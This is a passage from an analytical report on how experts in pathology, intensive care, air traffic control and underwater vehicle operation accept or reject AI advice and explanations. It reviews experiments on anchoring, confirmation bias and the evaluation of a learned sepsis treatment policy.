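The evidence of anchoring is also ambiguous. On average, participants moved about halfway from their first estimate to the AI's. Rosbach and colleagues cite 50% as roughly the rational weight for well-intentioned, independent advice and about 30% as the weight people usually give it, so the experts' average was close to the ideal. A better sign of undue influence is that they also moved towards the AI's estimate, though less far, when it was worse than their own first one. Still, someone who can't tell which of two estimates is worse may do well to average them.

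More experienced participants relied less on the AI. This would protect them from its errors, but the researchers point out that it could also lead them to ignore good advice.

Rosbach's two papers report three different biases from what seems to be one set of answers. The experiment clearly shows that the AI's estimate influenced experts, but it does not isolate confirmation bias. It also provides little evidence about explanations, because everyone who saw the AI's estimate could also see the example cells and coloured dots.

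The 2024 paper describes two other medical studies that found similar behaviour. In one, by Rosenbacke, doctors assessed the risk of recurring ear infections. Almost none of them changed a wrong decision when the AI agreed with it, and these cases made up two-thirds of all errors. However, few people would reconsider a diagnosis that a second opinion supports. The other study, by Wysocki and colleagues, deals more directly with explanations. Clinicians deciding whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19 used the AI's explanations to justify their first decision but did not abandon it when the explanations contradicted it.

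### What people learn from explanations

*Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) examined whether explanations change what people believe by testing them before, during and after they used an AI. In the first of two studies, 607 lay participants played an investment game. For each borrower, they saw ten traits, such as patience and competitiveness, and chose whether to invest 10 units of money. They got back 20 units if the borrower repaid and nothing otherwise, and they learned the results only at the end.

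The study had three stages:

1. Participants made ten decisions on their own.
2. They made 20 decisions about new borrowers with the help of an AI's predictions. One group also saw how much each trait had contributed to each prediction.
3. They made decisions about the first ten borrowers again, without the AI. The researchers did not point out that these were the same borrowers.

The explanations came from LIME, a feature-attribution method that makes small changes to the inputs of one case, records how the prediction changes and fits a simple formula to the results. In the second stage, the explanations more than tripled the weight that participants gave to competitiveness and nearly doubled the weight they gave to patience, two traits that had a large effect on the AI's predictions. Participants had at first relied most on agreeableness, which had almost no effect on the predictions, and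 the explanations reduced its weight by 45%. People can evidently take in an explanation that contradicts their initial judgment, at least while they are looking at it.

In the third stage, people who had seen only predictions weighed the traits much as they had at the start, while those who had seen explanations kept some of what they had learned. Bauer and colleagues report that explanations had more effect on people's lasting beliefs when they fitted what a person already thought than when they conflicted with it, so misconceptions could survive and even grow. The second study, in which 153 real-estate experts estimated asking prices for German apartments, examined this asymmetry further and tested whether the findings held for experts. Its explanations used SHAP scores, which researchers also use for robot controllers.

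Bayes' rule shows why such asymmetry is suspicious. Suppose an estate agent is 80% sure that a balcony adds a lot to an apartment's price, which is odds of 4 to 1. Evidence that is four times as likely if she is right should raise the odds to 16 to 1, or 94%, a rise of 14 points. Equally strong evidence against her should lower them to 1 to 1, or 50%, a drop of 30 points. Someone who moves further for the supporting evidence is doing the opposite of what the rule requires, provided the two pieces of evidence are equally strong.

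An experienced real estate agent who discounts a bizarre explanation may be using her knowledge well. If an explanation indicates that balconies make apartments cheaper, she could reasonably suspect that the model has picked up a quirk in its data. Even a faithful explanation describes only what the model does, so it is evidence about apartments only if the model is right about them. In the investment game, people with and without explanations expected the AI to be about equally accurate (72% and 71%). The explanations had evidently not damaged general trust in the AI, but participants might still have doubted particular scores.

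Despite this gap, Bauer and colleagues' experiment comes closer to isolating confirmation bias than the pathology experiment does. They compared people who saw explanations with people who saw only predictions, and measured beliefs before and after. Automation bias is unlikely to explain the results of the third stage, because participants no longer had the AI to follow. To rule out reasonable distrust as well, researchers would need to tell participants how reliable each explanation was and vary only whether it matched their beliefs.

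### Stories about scrambled charts

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied data scientists, who use explanations to check models before anyone relies on them. The researchers trained models on 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and planted several problems in the data. For example, they changed the age of one in ten high earners to 38, so the models predicted a sudden jump in income at that age.

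Eleven data scientists at a large technology company explored the data with one of two tools. One tool produced SHAP scores, and the other displayed a model that adds up a separate curve for each input. The researchers asked about six problems and counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing the problem. On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six, yet they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Only four questioned the jump at 38. One of the others said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

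The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw accurate charts. The others saw charts with the input names rearranged, so that the inputs with the least influence on the model appeared to have the most. People who saw the rearranged charts were less confident that the model was reasonable. But they were no less confident that the explanations were reasonable, and they rated the model about as ready for use as people with accurate charts did. Across all groups, about two-thirds rated the model favourably.

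Many participants made up stories to account for what they saw. One person with scrambled charts said it "makes actual sense" that a college-educated, married white person with a full-time private-sector job would have a high income. Another, who had accurate charts, thought the model was right to predict higher earnings for widowed people because they were more likely to inherit.

These stories resemble the officer's reading of the bright patch on the cargo ship. People can easily believe that education and marriage go with higher income, and could say so whichever inputs the chart put at the top. But the study doesn't show that confirmation bias was responsible, because it did not record what participants believed about income beforehand. Kaur and colleagues describe the behaviour as over-trust and misuse. Some participants trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available,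 which is closer to automation bias. Others could not read the charts, and more than half of participants failed to explain what the scores in a local explanation meant, even after a tutorial.

People with more machine-learning experience read the charts more accurately and gave the model lower readiness ratings. But one participant with four years' experience saw scrambled charts and reported no warning signs.

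Haste may explain some of these failures. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) reports a controlled experiment with 119 machine-learning practitioners. Those with access to interpretability tools spent about a fifth as long on the task as those without, and were 17% less accurate about the data and the model. The researchers attribute this to bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough. People who stop early will often settle on an answer they already found plausible, which looks like confirmation bias even if they would have accepted a different answer just as readily.

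### Committing first and looking for contrary evidence

None of these experiments tested a remedy. Rosbach and colleagues (2024) recommend training, better interface design and cognitive forcing (making people stop and reason before they accept an answer). They cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos that found cognitive forcing can reduce over-reliance on AI.

Having people write down their own answer before they see the AI's, a form of cognitive forcing, should keep them from anchoring on the AI, but it also gives them a belief to defend. After-Action Review for AI also has people make a judgment first, but its test did not measure whether they became more attached to their first answers. The pathologists also committed to an answer first, but they all did so, and weeks before they saw the AI's, so their results can't show whether committing helps.

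Another approach is to show people evidence against their view. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) proposes hypothesis-driven decision support, which starts from the answers a person is considering. In the pathology task, such a system might ask a pathologist for her estimate and then mark areas of the image that are evidence it is too high or too low. She could check those areas, whereas a bare number from the AI would leave her only to decide whether to trust it.

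Extra time might also reduce automation bias and anchoring. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study in which people predicting students' performance stayed closer to the AI's suggestion when they had less time. The pathologists likewise relied more on the AI during the countdown. But people could also use extra time to find reasons for their original view.

Any test of these remedies would have to count both the good advice people reject and the bad advice they accept. If the pathologists had refused to cross the 25% threshold whenever the AI disagreed with them, they would have avoided 38 errors but missed 29 corrections.

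## Intensive-care doctors and a learned policy for treating sepsis

In the pathology experiment, the researchers had a reference value for every image, so they could tell good advice from bad. Doctors who treat sepsis have no such value, so when a doctor rejects a machine's advice, it is often impossible to say whether she has made a mistake.

Sepsis is a severe infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure. Blood pressure often falls, and doctors raise it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, doctors have traditionally given fluids until the patient stops improving and started vasopressors only if blood pressure was still too low. Too little treatment deprives the organs of blood, and too much can also damage them. Experts still disagree about the right balance between the two treatments.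 More than 40% of patients who need vasopressors die in hospital.

### The AI Clinician

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, used reinforcement learning to look for a better balance. Their AI Clinician is a learned policy that recommends doses. Because experimenting on patients would be dangerous, it learned only from the records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions at one American teaching hospital.

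The researchers built it in four steps:

1. They divided up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour blocks, each with 48 variables such as vital signs and laboratory results.
2. A clustering algorithm sorted the blocks into 750 groups of similar cases. Each group is a state, and the policy treats all patients in the same state alike.
3. They divided the doses of each treatment into five levels, which gives a grid of 25 possible actions.
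4. They set a reward of 100 points if the patient was alive after 90 days and a penalty of 100 if not.

An algorithm called policy iteration then computed a dose for every state. It starts with some policy, estimates the Q-value of each action under that policy, switches to the action with the highest value in each state, and repeats until the policy stops changing.

The policy tended to recommend less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. In a second set of records, covering 79,073 admissions to 128 hospitals, doctors gave vasopressors 17% of the time, and the policy would have given them 30% of the time. *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care*, which describes training similar policies, notes that most doctors give two to three litres of fluid before they start a vasopressor. A doctor with that habit would be as surprised by a recommendation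 to start a vasopressor early as the officer was by the ferry's early turn.

### Scoring a policy on patients it never treated

Komorowski and colleagues had to estimate how patients would have fared under the policy from records of what happened under their doctors. They used weighted importance sampling, which gives the most weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy would have done. Each patient's weight w is a product over all the time steps, and the policy's estimated value is a weighted average of the patients' returns G:

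w = product of (chance that the policy gives the recorded dose ÷ chance that doctors give it)

value = sum of (w × G) ÷ sum of w

Suppose doctors choose a certain dose for 20% of patients in some state. If the policy always chooses that dose there, the step multiplies the patient's weight by 1 ÷ 0.2, or 5. If the policy never chooses it, the weight becomes zero, which excludes the patient's whole record.

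On the second set of records, the median estimated value was 56.9 for the doctors' treatment and 84.5 for the policy. If every patient ends at +100 or −100 and distant rewards count in full, these values imply death rates of about 22% and 8%. That would be a surprisingly large improvement in a field where, as Komorowski and colleagues point out, 10 to 15 years of attempts to find new treatments had failed.

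The estimate is doubtful, partly because it may rest on very few patients. Records last about 14 time steps on average. If doctors had an independent 50% chance of matching the policy's dose at each step, they would match it throughout for only about one patient in 16,000, or about five in nearly 80,000 admissions. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) concludes that all the estimators of this kind it considers are unreliable for sepsis treatment.

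The researchers also found that patients who received doses closest to the policy's recommendations had the lowest mortality. But a patient who is recovering well needs little of either treatment, so the doctor and the policy will both choose low doses. Large gaps between their doses occur mainly when one of them chooses a high dose, which is more likely with very sick patients.

Jeter and colleagues (2019) challenged the result in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. One of their objections was that a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that the method can compare a no-drug policy only with records of untreated patients, who are the healthiest. They argued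 that the AI Clinician could not be benefiting in the same way, since it recommends more vasopressor than doctors give.

This answers the specific criticism but gives little reason to trust the score. A method that can rank an obviously bad policy above the doctors can't show that a policy whose quality is less obvious is good. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) makes a similar point about a policy that withholds treatment from critically ill patients. Doctors almost always treat these patients, so the evaluation would give almost no weight to those who died, and the policy would look excellent.

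A policy learned from patient records can also make strange recommendations because of patterns in those records. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes one that recommended less aggressive treatment for patients with severe sepsis. Doctors treat the sickest patients most aggressively, and those patients die most often, so aggressive treatment can look like the cause of death.

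Komorowski and colleagues had tried to prevent such problems by limiting the AI Clinician to doses that doctors gave fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended dose. But 5% is a low threshold, and the other 237 states did not meet it. The few patients who received an unusual dose may also have differed from the rest in ways that the 48 variables don't capture.

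Still, the policy's preference for early vasopressors is plausible, because some clinical studies had already suggested that they help, partly by sparing patients excess fluid. In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues also cite trials in which treatments that improved blood pressure or urine output led to worse long-term survival. A doctor who judges the policy by the next blood-pressure reading could therefore reject a good dose.

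The records therefore can't show whether the policy's unusual doses are valid but unexpected behaviour or artefacts. A clinical trial could show this. The researchers themselves wrote in 2019 that the system was nowhere near ready to direct treatment.

### Which doses are clearly dangerous?

It may be easier to agree on what doctors should never do. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) used expert opinion and earlier research to define four hazardous decisions, then counted how often doctors had made them when the conditions for them arose.

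| Hazardous decision | How often doctors made it |
|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid, despite very low blood pressure | 53.7% |
| Maximum vasopressor, despite high blood pressure | 2.5% |
| No fluid, despite low pressure in both the arteries and the central veins | 53.8% |
| Maximum fluid, despite normal blood pressure and signs of fluid overload | 37.4% |

The AI Clinician made significantly fewer of these hazardous decisions than the doctors in three of the four situations. The researchers then retrained it with a 30-point penalty for each one, which brought its total to 12% below the doctors'.

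The doctors' figures show that even an unsafe dose is hard to define. Either doctors endangered more than half of the patients with very low blood pressure, or they could see something at the bedside that the rule leaves out. Festor and colleagues suggest that some doctors tolerated low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well, and note that some patients with brain injuries need high pressure. The rules also apply to each dose separately, so a policy could avoid all four hazards at every step and still result in a poor course of treatment.

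### Advice with and without an explanation

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) tested how the AI Clinician's advice affects the doses doctors choose. On a computer, 86 intensive-care doctors viewed real patients' records and chose fluid and vasopressor doses for the next hour. After four practice cases, each doctor saw 12 patients, some with no advice, some with the range of doses other doctors had given, some with the AI Clinician's dose, and some with that dose and an explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the researchers could compare their doses.

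| Added information | Average shift in fluid (ml per hour) | Average shift in vasopressor (µg per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI dose | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI dose with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The shifts measure how far doses moved, up or down, from the average dose without advice. Only the two AI conditions differed significantly from the condition without advice, and a suggested dose with an explanation influenced doctors no more than the dose alone. Doctors who rated the explanations as useful were no more likely to follow the explained advice.

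The explanation was an unusual feature attribution. It listed the five variables on which the patient was closest to the average for her state, the group in which the software had placed her. A doctor could use the list to see why the software chose that group and to check whether the patient was typical of it. The list didn't explain why the recommended dose was best for the group, so the doctor couldn't use it to check the dose.

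Several doctors complained that the listed variables were not physiologically plausible. They may have mistaken a list of similarities for a list of medical reasons. A variable can rank highly because the patient's value is typical of the group, even if it has little to do with how much fluid the patient needs. A doctor who misread the list this way could reject a sound dose because of an accurate explanation.

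The data can't show whether doctors used the explanations to test the advice or to justify a dose they already favoured. The researchers showed the advice without first asking each doctor what dose they would give, and they acknowledge that they don't know in detail how the doctors reasoned.

### Safe and dangerous advice on a simulated ward

The same group next built a simulated intensive-care ward with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports the decisions of the 38 doctors who took part. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports where 19 of them looked.

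Each doctor examined six patients. For each patient, the doctor chose doses, saw an AI recommendation with four explanations, and then chose again. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves instead of taking them from a real policy. They made four safe and two dangerous, through extreme overdosing or underdosing. The doctors also said whether they would stop the recommended treatment if a machine were about to give it automatically, which is close to deciding whether to intervene while an agent is running.

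Doctors stopped 83% of the 76 dangerous recommendations (about 63) and 29% of the 152 safe ones (about 44). Stopping the safe ones was arguably unnecessary, but "safe" meant only that the dose was not extreme, and a doctor could reasonably prefer a different one. The paper's abstract gives 92% for the dangerous recommendations, but that figure includes doctors who asked for a senior opinion, so it isn't comparable with the 29%.

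If dangerous advice were rarer on a real ward, a larger share of the recommendations doctors stopped would be safe. Suppose one recommendation in 20 is dangerous and doctors stop the same percentages of dangerous and safe recommendations as before. Out of 1,000 recommendations, they would stop about 42 dangerous ones and 276 safe ones, so nearly nine in ten of those they stopped would be safe. Doctors might, however, become less suspicious of a system that was seldom wrong.

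The eye-tracking glasses recorded an average of 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) on the AI screen when the advice was dangerous and 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the additional fixations were on the recommendation itself. Each explanation received about 94 fixations with dangerous advice and 75 with safe advice. This difference was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a real one. Doctors didn't look back at the chart, monitor or patient significantly more often after dangerous advice.

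This suggests that doctors recognised the dangerous doses by comparing them with what they already thought right, and didn't use the explanations to investigate. This comparison worked well here because the doses were extreme. It would work much less well for a policy that is valuable because it departs from common practice. Festor and colleagues call this difficulty the "mysterious oracle dilemma". A system that improves on current care must sometimes recommend doses that doctors wouldn't choose, and doctors have to tell those doses from its errors.

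The study was a poor test of whether explanations could help doctors tell safe advice from dangerous advice. For each patient, the researchers showed the same explanations with the safe dose as with the dangerous one. Even a doctor who studied them closely would have learned little about whether the dose was safe, so ignoring them may have been sensible. The researchers also can't tell from gaze whether a doctor who read an explanation was testing the advice or looking for a reason to refuse it.

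Doctors changed at least one dose in 46% of cases after seeing the advice. Dangerous advice moved vasopressor doses by an average of 0.08 µg per kg per minute, compared with 0.01 for safe advice, partly because the dangerous doses were so far from the doctors' own. The doctors it influenced most tended to ask for a second opinion, which would probably catch many of the errors on a real ward. Only two of the 38 doctors gave in when the nurse argued against their decision about stopping the treatment. Both were junior doctors, and both then accepted dangerous advice.

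### Taking part of the advice

A yes-or-no question about stopping treatment hides much of what doctors do with a recommendation. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while treating real patient cases with the AI Clinician's advice. They describe four patterns:

- **Ignore:** the advice affects none of the clinician's decisions.
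- **Rely:** the clinician accepts some part of the advice in every decision.
- **Consider:** the clinician either accepts or overrides each recommendation as a whole.
- **Negotiate:** the clinician decides which parts to follow, change or delay.

For example, a doctor who negotiates might start the vasopressor but give more fluid than the policy recommends, or wait to see whether fluid alone is enough.

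Explanations made the clinicians more confident in the AI and in their own decisions, but didn't appear to change how often they agreed with its advice. One would expect this result if clinicians used explanations to support choices they had already made, or if the explanations reassured clinicians who had good reasons for their choices. Thinking aloud gives better evidence of clinicians' reasoning than the final dose they choose, but people can present a later justification as their original reason. Nagendran and colleagues add that having to talk may change how doctors approach the task.

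Interviews give a more direct hint of confirmation bias. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a study of prediction tools, several clinicians wanted explanations that matched their own understanding of a case. A senior doctor preferred one method because "it fits with my ground truth". Others valued a plausible explanation because it might make them reconsider. The clinicians were describing what they want, so the interviews don't show how an explanation would change a treatment.

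The largest recent experiment found that doctors could improve on poor advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical-care physicians up to six difficult cases each. Their system, a different one from the AI Clinician, used the records of similar patients to predict the risk of death under 12 treatment plans, then ranked the plans. On past records, its advice scored better than doctors' decisions overall, but not in some kinds of complex case.

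Each physician received one type of advice and treated one case without advice. A panel of five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand.

| Advice | Optimal choices | If physicians had always followed it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

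Physicians shown a single recommendation did significantly better than those shown options to avoid. They also did better than unaided physicians, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.077). They were more likely than unaided physicians to choose the recommended plan, whether it was good or poor. But when it was poor, they often chose a plan one step away on the dose grid, and these choices were much more likely to be optimal than choices further away.

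Sivaraman and colleagues believe the recommendation prompted physicians to reconsider the patient's case. A few physicians said so, including one who felt someone was judging her decision. But a physician who compromises between her own plan and the machine's will also end up close to the machine's. Since the researchers did not record what each physician would have done in the same case without advice, they can't fully separate reconsidering from compromising. The experiment varied the form of the advice and did not test explanations, so it can't show whether physicians would use them to check a recommendation or to defend their own choice.

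The scoring also limits what we can learn from the experiment about surprising advice, because the panel's ratings measure how closely a choice matches expert opinion. If a system found a better treatment that experts had overlooked, physicians who followed it would score lower.

### One dose from a course of treatment

In the experiments by Nagendran, Festor and their colleagues, doctors chose a dose for the next hour and then moved on to another patient. Festor and colleagues explain that following each patient through several decisions would have multiplied the number of scenarios and made them hard to compare. But the AI Clinician's recommendation for one four-hour block depends on what it would recommend in later blocks, because its Q-values estimate outcomes for a patient who continues to receive the policy's doses.

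In a made-up case, the policy recommends a small dose of vasopressor and very little fluid. It estimates an 80% chance of survival with this treatment, which gives a Q-value of 60 (80 points for survival minus 20 for death). It estimates a 75% chance with the usual approach of giving fluid first, which gives a Q-value of 50. The doctor compromises by starting the vasopressor but also giving two litres of fluid over the next eight hours, as she normally would. Neither estimate applies to this combined treatment. At the next step, the policy will recommend a dose for the patient's new state, with no record of why the doctor departed from its last recommendation.

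One of the explanations on the simulated ward described both Q-values in words. She could learn from such an explanation that the policy's dose is expected to do better, but not why. The ten-point difference might come from fewer patients developing fluid overload two days later, or from a quirk in the records of a few unusual patients. A list of important variables would probably look much the same in both cases.

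She also can't tell from the dose what should happen next. It might be part of a short course of vasopressor to avoid giving fluid, or the first step towards much higher doses, which she would want to prevent. If the patient's blood pressure is still low four hours later, she can't tell whether the policy's estimate allowed for that or the treatment is failing.

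## Sound behaviour rejected by air traffic controllers and vehicle operators

The rejection of sound advice is easier to study in air traffic control than in medicine. A doctor who turns down an unusual dose may never learn whether it would have helped, but a simulator can show whether an instruction keeps two aircraft far enough apart. Researchers can therefore give controllers advice known to be safe and count how often they refuse it.

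### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

Air traffic controllers must keep aircraft at cruising altitudes at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. When two aircraft are on course to get closer than this, which is called a conflict, controllers can turn either aircraft or change its speed, and several solutions usually work. *Will Controllers Accept a Machine That Thinks Like They Think?* (Hilburn, Westin and Borst, 2014) examined whether controllers prefer a machine that solves conflicts in their own style, a match the paper calls strategic conformance. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes the experiment in full.

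Sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland took part, three of them trainees near the end of their training. In the first week, each controller worked through 16 two-minute traffic scenarios without help. Each scenario contained one planned conflict among other traffic. The researchers made the 16 scenarios by rotating and relabelling four originals so that nobody would notice the repeats.

The researchers spent the next two weeks turning the recorded solutions into advice. The same controllers then returned to work with what they believed was an automated adviser, although there was no algorithm and therefore no agent. Half the advice repeated the controller's own earlier solution to the conflict. The other half came from a colleague who had solved it in a different but workable way, for example by turning the other aircraft. Controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each suggestion,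 and could use their own solution if they rejected it. Afterwards they said they had not recognised the replays.

| | Own earlier solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Average agreement (in standard deviations from the mean) | +0.23 | −0.23 |
| Average response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |

All three differences were statistically significant. Controllers rejected a quarter of the replays of their own solutions (64 of 256). TU Delft's project page, *MUFASA 2*, gives a count of 61.

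When a controller rejects a real algorithm's solution, the solution may be worse than her own or merely different. This design largely separates the two possibilities, because every piece of advice was a workable solution from someone in the same group, and one controller's own solution could be unfamiliar advice to another. Danger therefore can't explain why controllers rejected 43% of their colleagues' solutions but only 25% of their own. Since they rejected some of their own solutions when these were replayed, unfamiliarity accounts for only about 18 percentage points of the 43% in this experiment.

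Still, a safe solution can be a poor one. Westin acknowledges that the geometry of the conflicts favoured some solutions, such as those with the shortest detour. If most controllers found the short detour, the "different" solution they saw later would often have been longer. The researchers also told the controllers that the advice would always solve the conflict, though not always in the best way, and encouraged them to find solutions they preferred. Rejecting advice under those instructions is a much milder response than judging it to be a fault.

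Controllers accepted more advice in busy traffic (74.6%) than in light traffic (57.0%). Whose solution it was also seemed to affect their agreement ratings less in busy traffic, although that result could be due to chance (p = 0.095). Westin suggests that controllers under time pressure didn't fully evaluate the advice. The pathologists who worked against a countdown also relied more on their AI.

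### Why would anyone reject their own solution?

Controllers may reject sound solutions because their own choices are inconsistent. In a follow-up study, *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn had 14 Swedish controllers each solve the same right-angle conflict four times. Each controller chose which aircraft to move. Seven always sent it behind the other aircraft, four always sent it in front, and three did each twice. But only three always turned the same aircraft to the right.

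Most controllers therefore had a consistent general style but varied the details. A replay copies those details too, so a controller could reject her own earlier solution because that day she would have turned the other aircraft. Westin and colleagues think this variation could explain why controllers rejected a quarter of the replays. If so, some replays were not typical of the controller, and the experiment may have understated the effect of style.

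Controllers took 6.0 seconds on average to reject their own solutions and 7.2 to reject a colleague's, although Westin had expected them to reject the less familiar ones faster. He suggests that some of the rejected replays were poor solutions and that controllers remembered them as poor. Controllers completed all the unaided runs first, so they could have learned better solutions by the time they saw their old ones.

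Another possibility is that controllers dislike advice from machines. Five experienced controllers from the Swedish group received advice that the researchers attributed sometimes to a colleague and sometimes to automation. They accepted 19 of 20 suggestions, so acceptance rates could show almost no difference between the two sources. In questionnaires, however, they rated identical solutions as somewhat safer and more like their own when these were attributed to a colleague. The sample is tiny, and two participants admitted accepting advice they disagreed with, so acceptance is an imperfect measure of what controllers thought.

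The display might also have been at fault. The remaining nine participants, all trainees, used two versions of a diagram showing which headings would cause a conflict. One version covered only the aircraft's current speed and the other every speed it could fly. Trainees felt the fuller diagram made the reasons for a solution much easier to understand, yet they accepted no more advice with it. They accepted 14 of 18 suggestions in their own style and 12 of 18 in another style.

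This is the closest the project came to testing explanations, but it was only a loose test. Both diagrams showed what limited the aircraft's movements, but not why the adviser preferred one safe manoeuvre to another, which a contrastive explanation would have shown. The case for strategic conformance still depends mainly on the first experiment, because the follow-ups were too small to confirm or overturn it.

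### Marking AI agents like trainees

In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) judged two real agents by the standards that the British air traffic company NATS applies to new trainees. Neither agent is a learned policy. Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, and Falcon searches for efficient routes by repeatedly adjusting its plans and keeping the better ones.

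Each agent controlled simulated traffic in three half-hour exam exercises that the developers had not seen. Instructors from the training college watched, graded each competency on a four-point scale and justified their grades in writing. A certified assessor then read the reports and gave a final verdict. Trainees are assessed on six competencies, but the researchers left out communication and human factors, which includes a student's attitude to training.

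| Competency | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling (instructing aircraft effectively) | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination with neighbouring sectors | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

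Both agents failed on safety even though the assessor's comments record no case of aircraft getting too close. Trainees learn to give instructions that keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows. A controller might clear an aircraft to climb only to a level 1,000 feet below another, so that the two stay separated if the radio fails. The comments on Hawk list six failures to ensure separation in this way, as well as one unsafe instruction.

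The scheme has no separate mark for unusual instructions, but such instructions seem to have affected the grades for controlling. Falcon scored lower than Hawk on controlling, and Carvell and colleagues attribute this to style. Hawk's rules came from experts, so its techniques looked natural to the instructors. Falcon tended to choose highly optimised paths over the orderly, repeatable methods that the college teaches.

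An instructor who rejects an agent's efficient path may have a good reason rather than a prejudice against it. A path that works only if the next instruction arrives on time is fragile, because a pilot may respond slowly or the wind may change. Other departures from the taught method may be robust. To tell the two apart, an instructor has to ask what would happen over the next few minutes if the agent did nothing more. A single grade for controlling doesn't show whether a fragile or a robust departure lowered it.

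The researchers also checked whether instructors agreed with one another. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 recorded runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. Their rankings correlated moderately well (0.59 on average, where 1 is perfect agreement), and they were about as consistent on agents as on people. This suggests that the grades didn't just reflect individual whims, but these instructors all teach the same techniques, so they could share a bias against other techniques.

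### Aborted missions at sea

A controller can see every aircraft on the radar, but an underwater vehicle has so little bandwidth that its operator must judge its behaviour from limited updates. In a hypothetical case, a vehicle surveying a pipeline leaves its planned track to go round an obstacle. The operator sees two position reports off the track, suspects a navigation fault and calls the vehicle back. The survey is lost even though the vehicle was working correctly.

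Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues warn in *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour* that some valid and appropriate behaviour may still confuse operators, which can lead to aborted missions and a false picture of how the vehicle works. They make the point in passing, citing a 2017 paper by Hastie, Liu and Patron, *Trust triggers for multimodal command and control interfaces*. The danger is plausible, but they don't count aborted missions or describe a particular one, so it is unclear from their paper how common the problem is.

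Their remedy is a program that explains the vehicle's current behaviour in a sentence. The vehicle's software combines a planner with a system that reacts to events, and is not a learned policy. The researchers trained a decision tree to imitate how this software chose among six behaviours, such as surveying, holding position and avoiding an obstacle. A second program turned the result into text, such as a message that the vehicle was taking a different path to avoid an obstacle. An operator who received that message with the two stray position reports would have much less reason to abort.

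The tree identified the behaviour correctly about 90% of the time in simulation and 99% of the time in a trial with two surface vehicles in Boston. The trial was easier in one respect, because the vehicles never had to hold position. Mistakes could cause the confusion that the system is meant to prevent. In one simulated mission, the explanation described a vehicle as still travelling to the survey area when it had already begun the survey. An operator who saw the vehicle going back and forth might well conclude that it was lost. The researchers evaluated the explanations only informally, so it is unknown whether operators given the explanations would abort fewer sound missions.

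### Making agents do what people expect

If surprise leads people to reject sound behaviour, developers could train agents to be less surprising. Gong and Zhang, in *Explicable Policy Search*, do this with reinforcement learning. Their agent looks for the policy that maximises

expected return − λ · D(p_A ‖ p_H)

Here p_A is the probability of each course of events under the agent's policy, and p_H is the probability the human observer would assign to it. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p_A / p_H) over what the agent does. It is zero if the agent behaves exactly as the observer expects and grows as the agent does things the observer thought unlikely. The factor λ sets how much return the agent will give up to avoid surprising the observer.

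The ferry from the start of the report shows how this can reduce safety. Turning early was worth 24 points to the agent and holding course was worth 15. Suppose the ferry must do one or the other, and the officer thinks an early turn is 10% likely. The divergence is log(1/0.1), or about 2.3, for turning and log(1/0.9), or about 0.1, for holding course. If λ is 2, turning still scores higher, at 19.4 points against 14.8. If λ is 5, holding course scores higher, at 14.5 against 12.5. The ferry then runs a 15% chance of a close pass instead of 2%, only because the officer finds holding course less odd.

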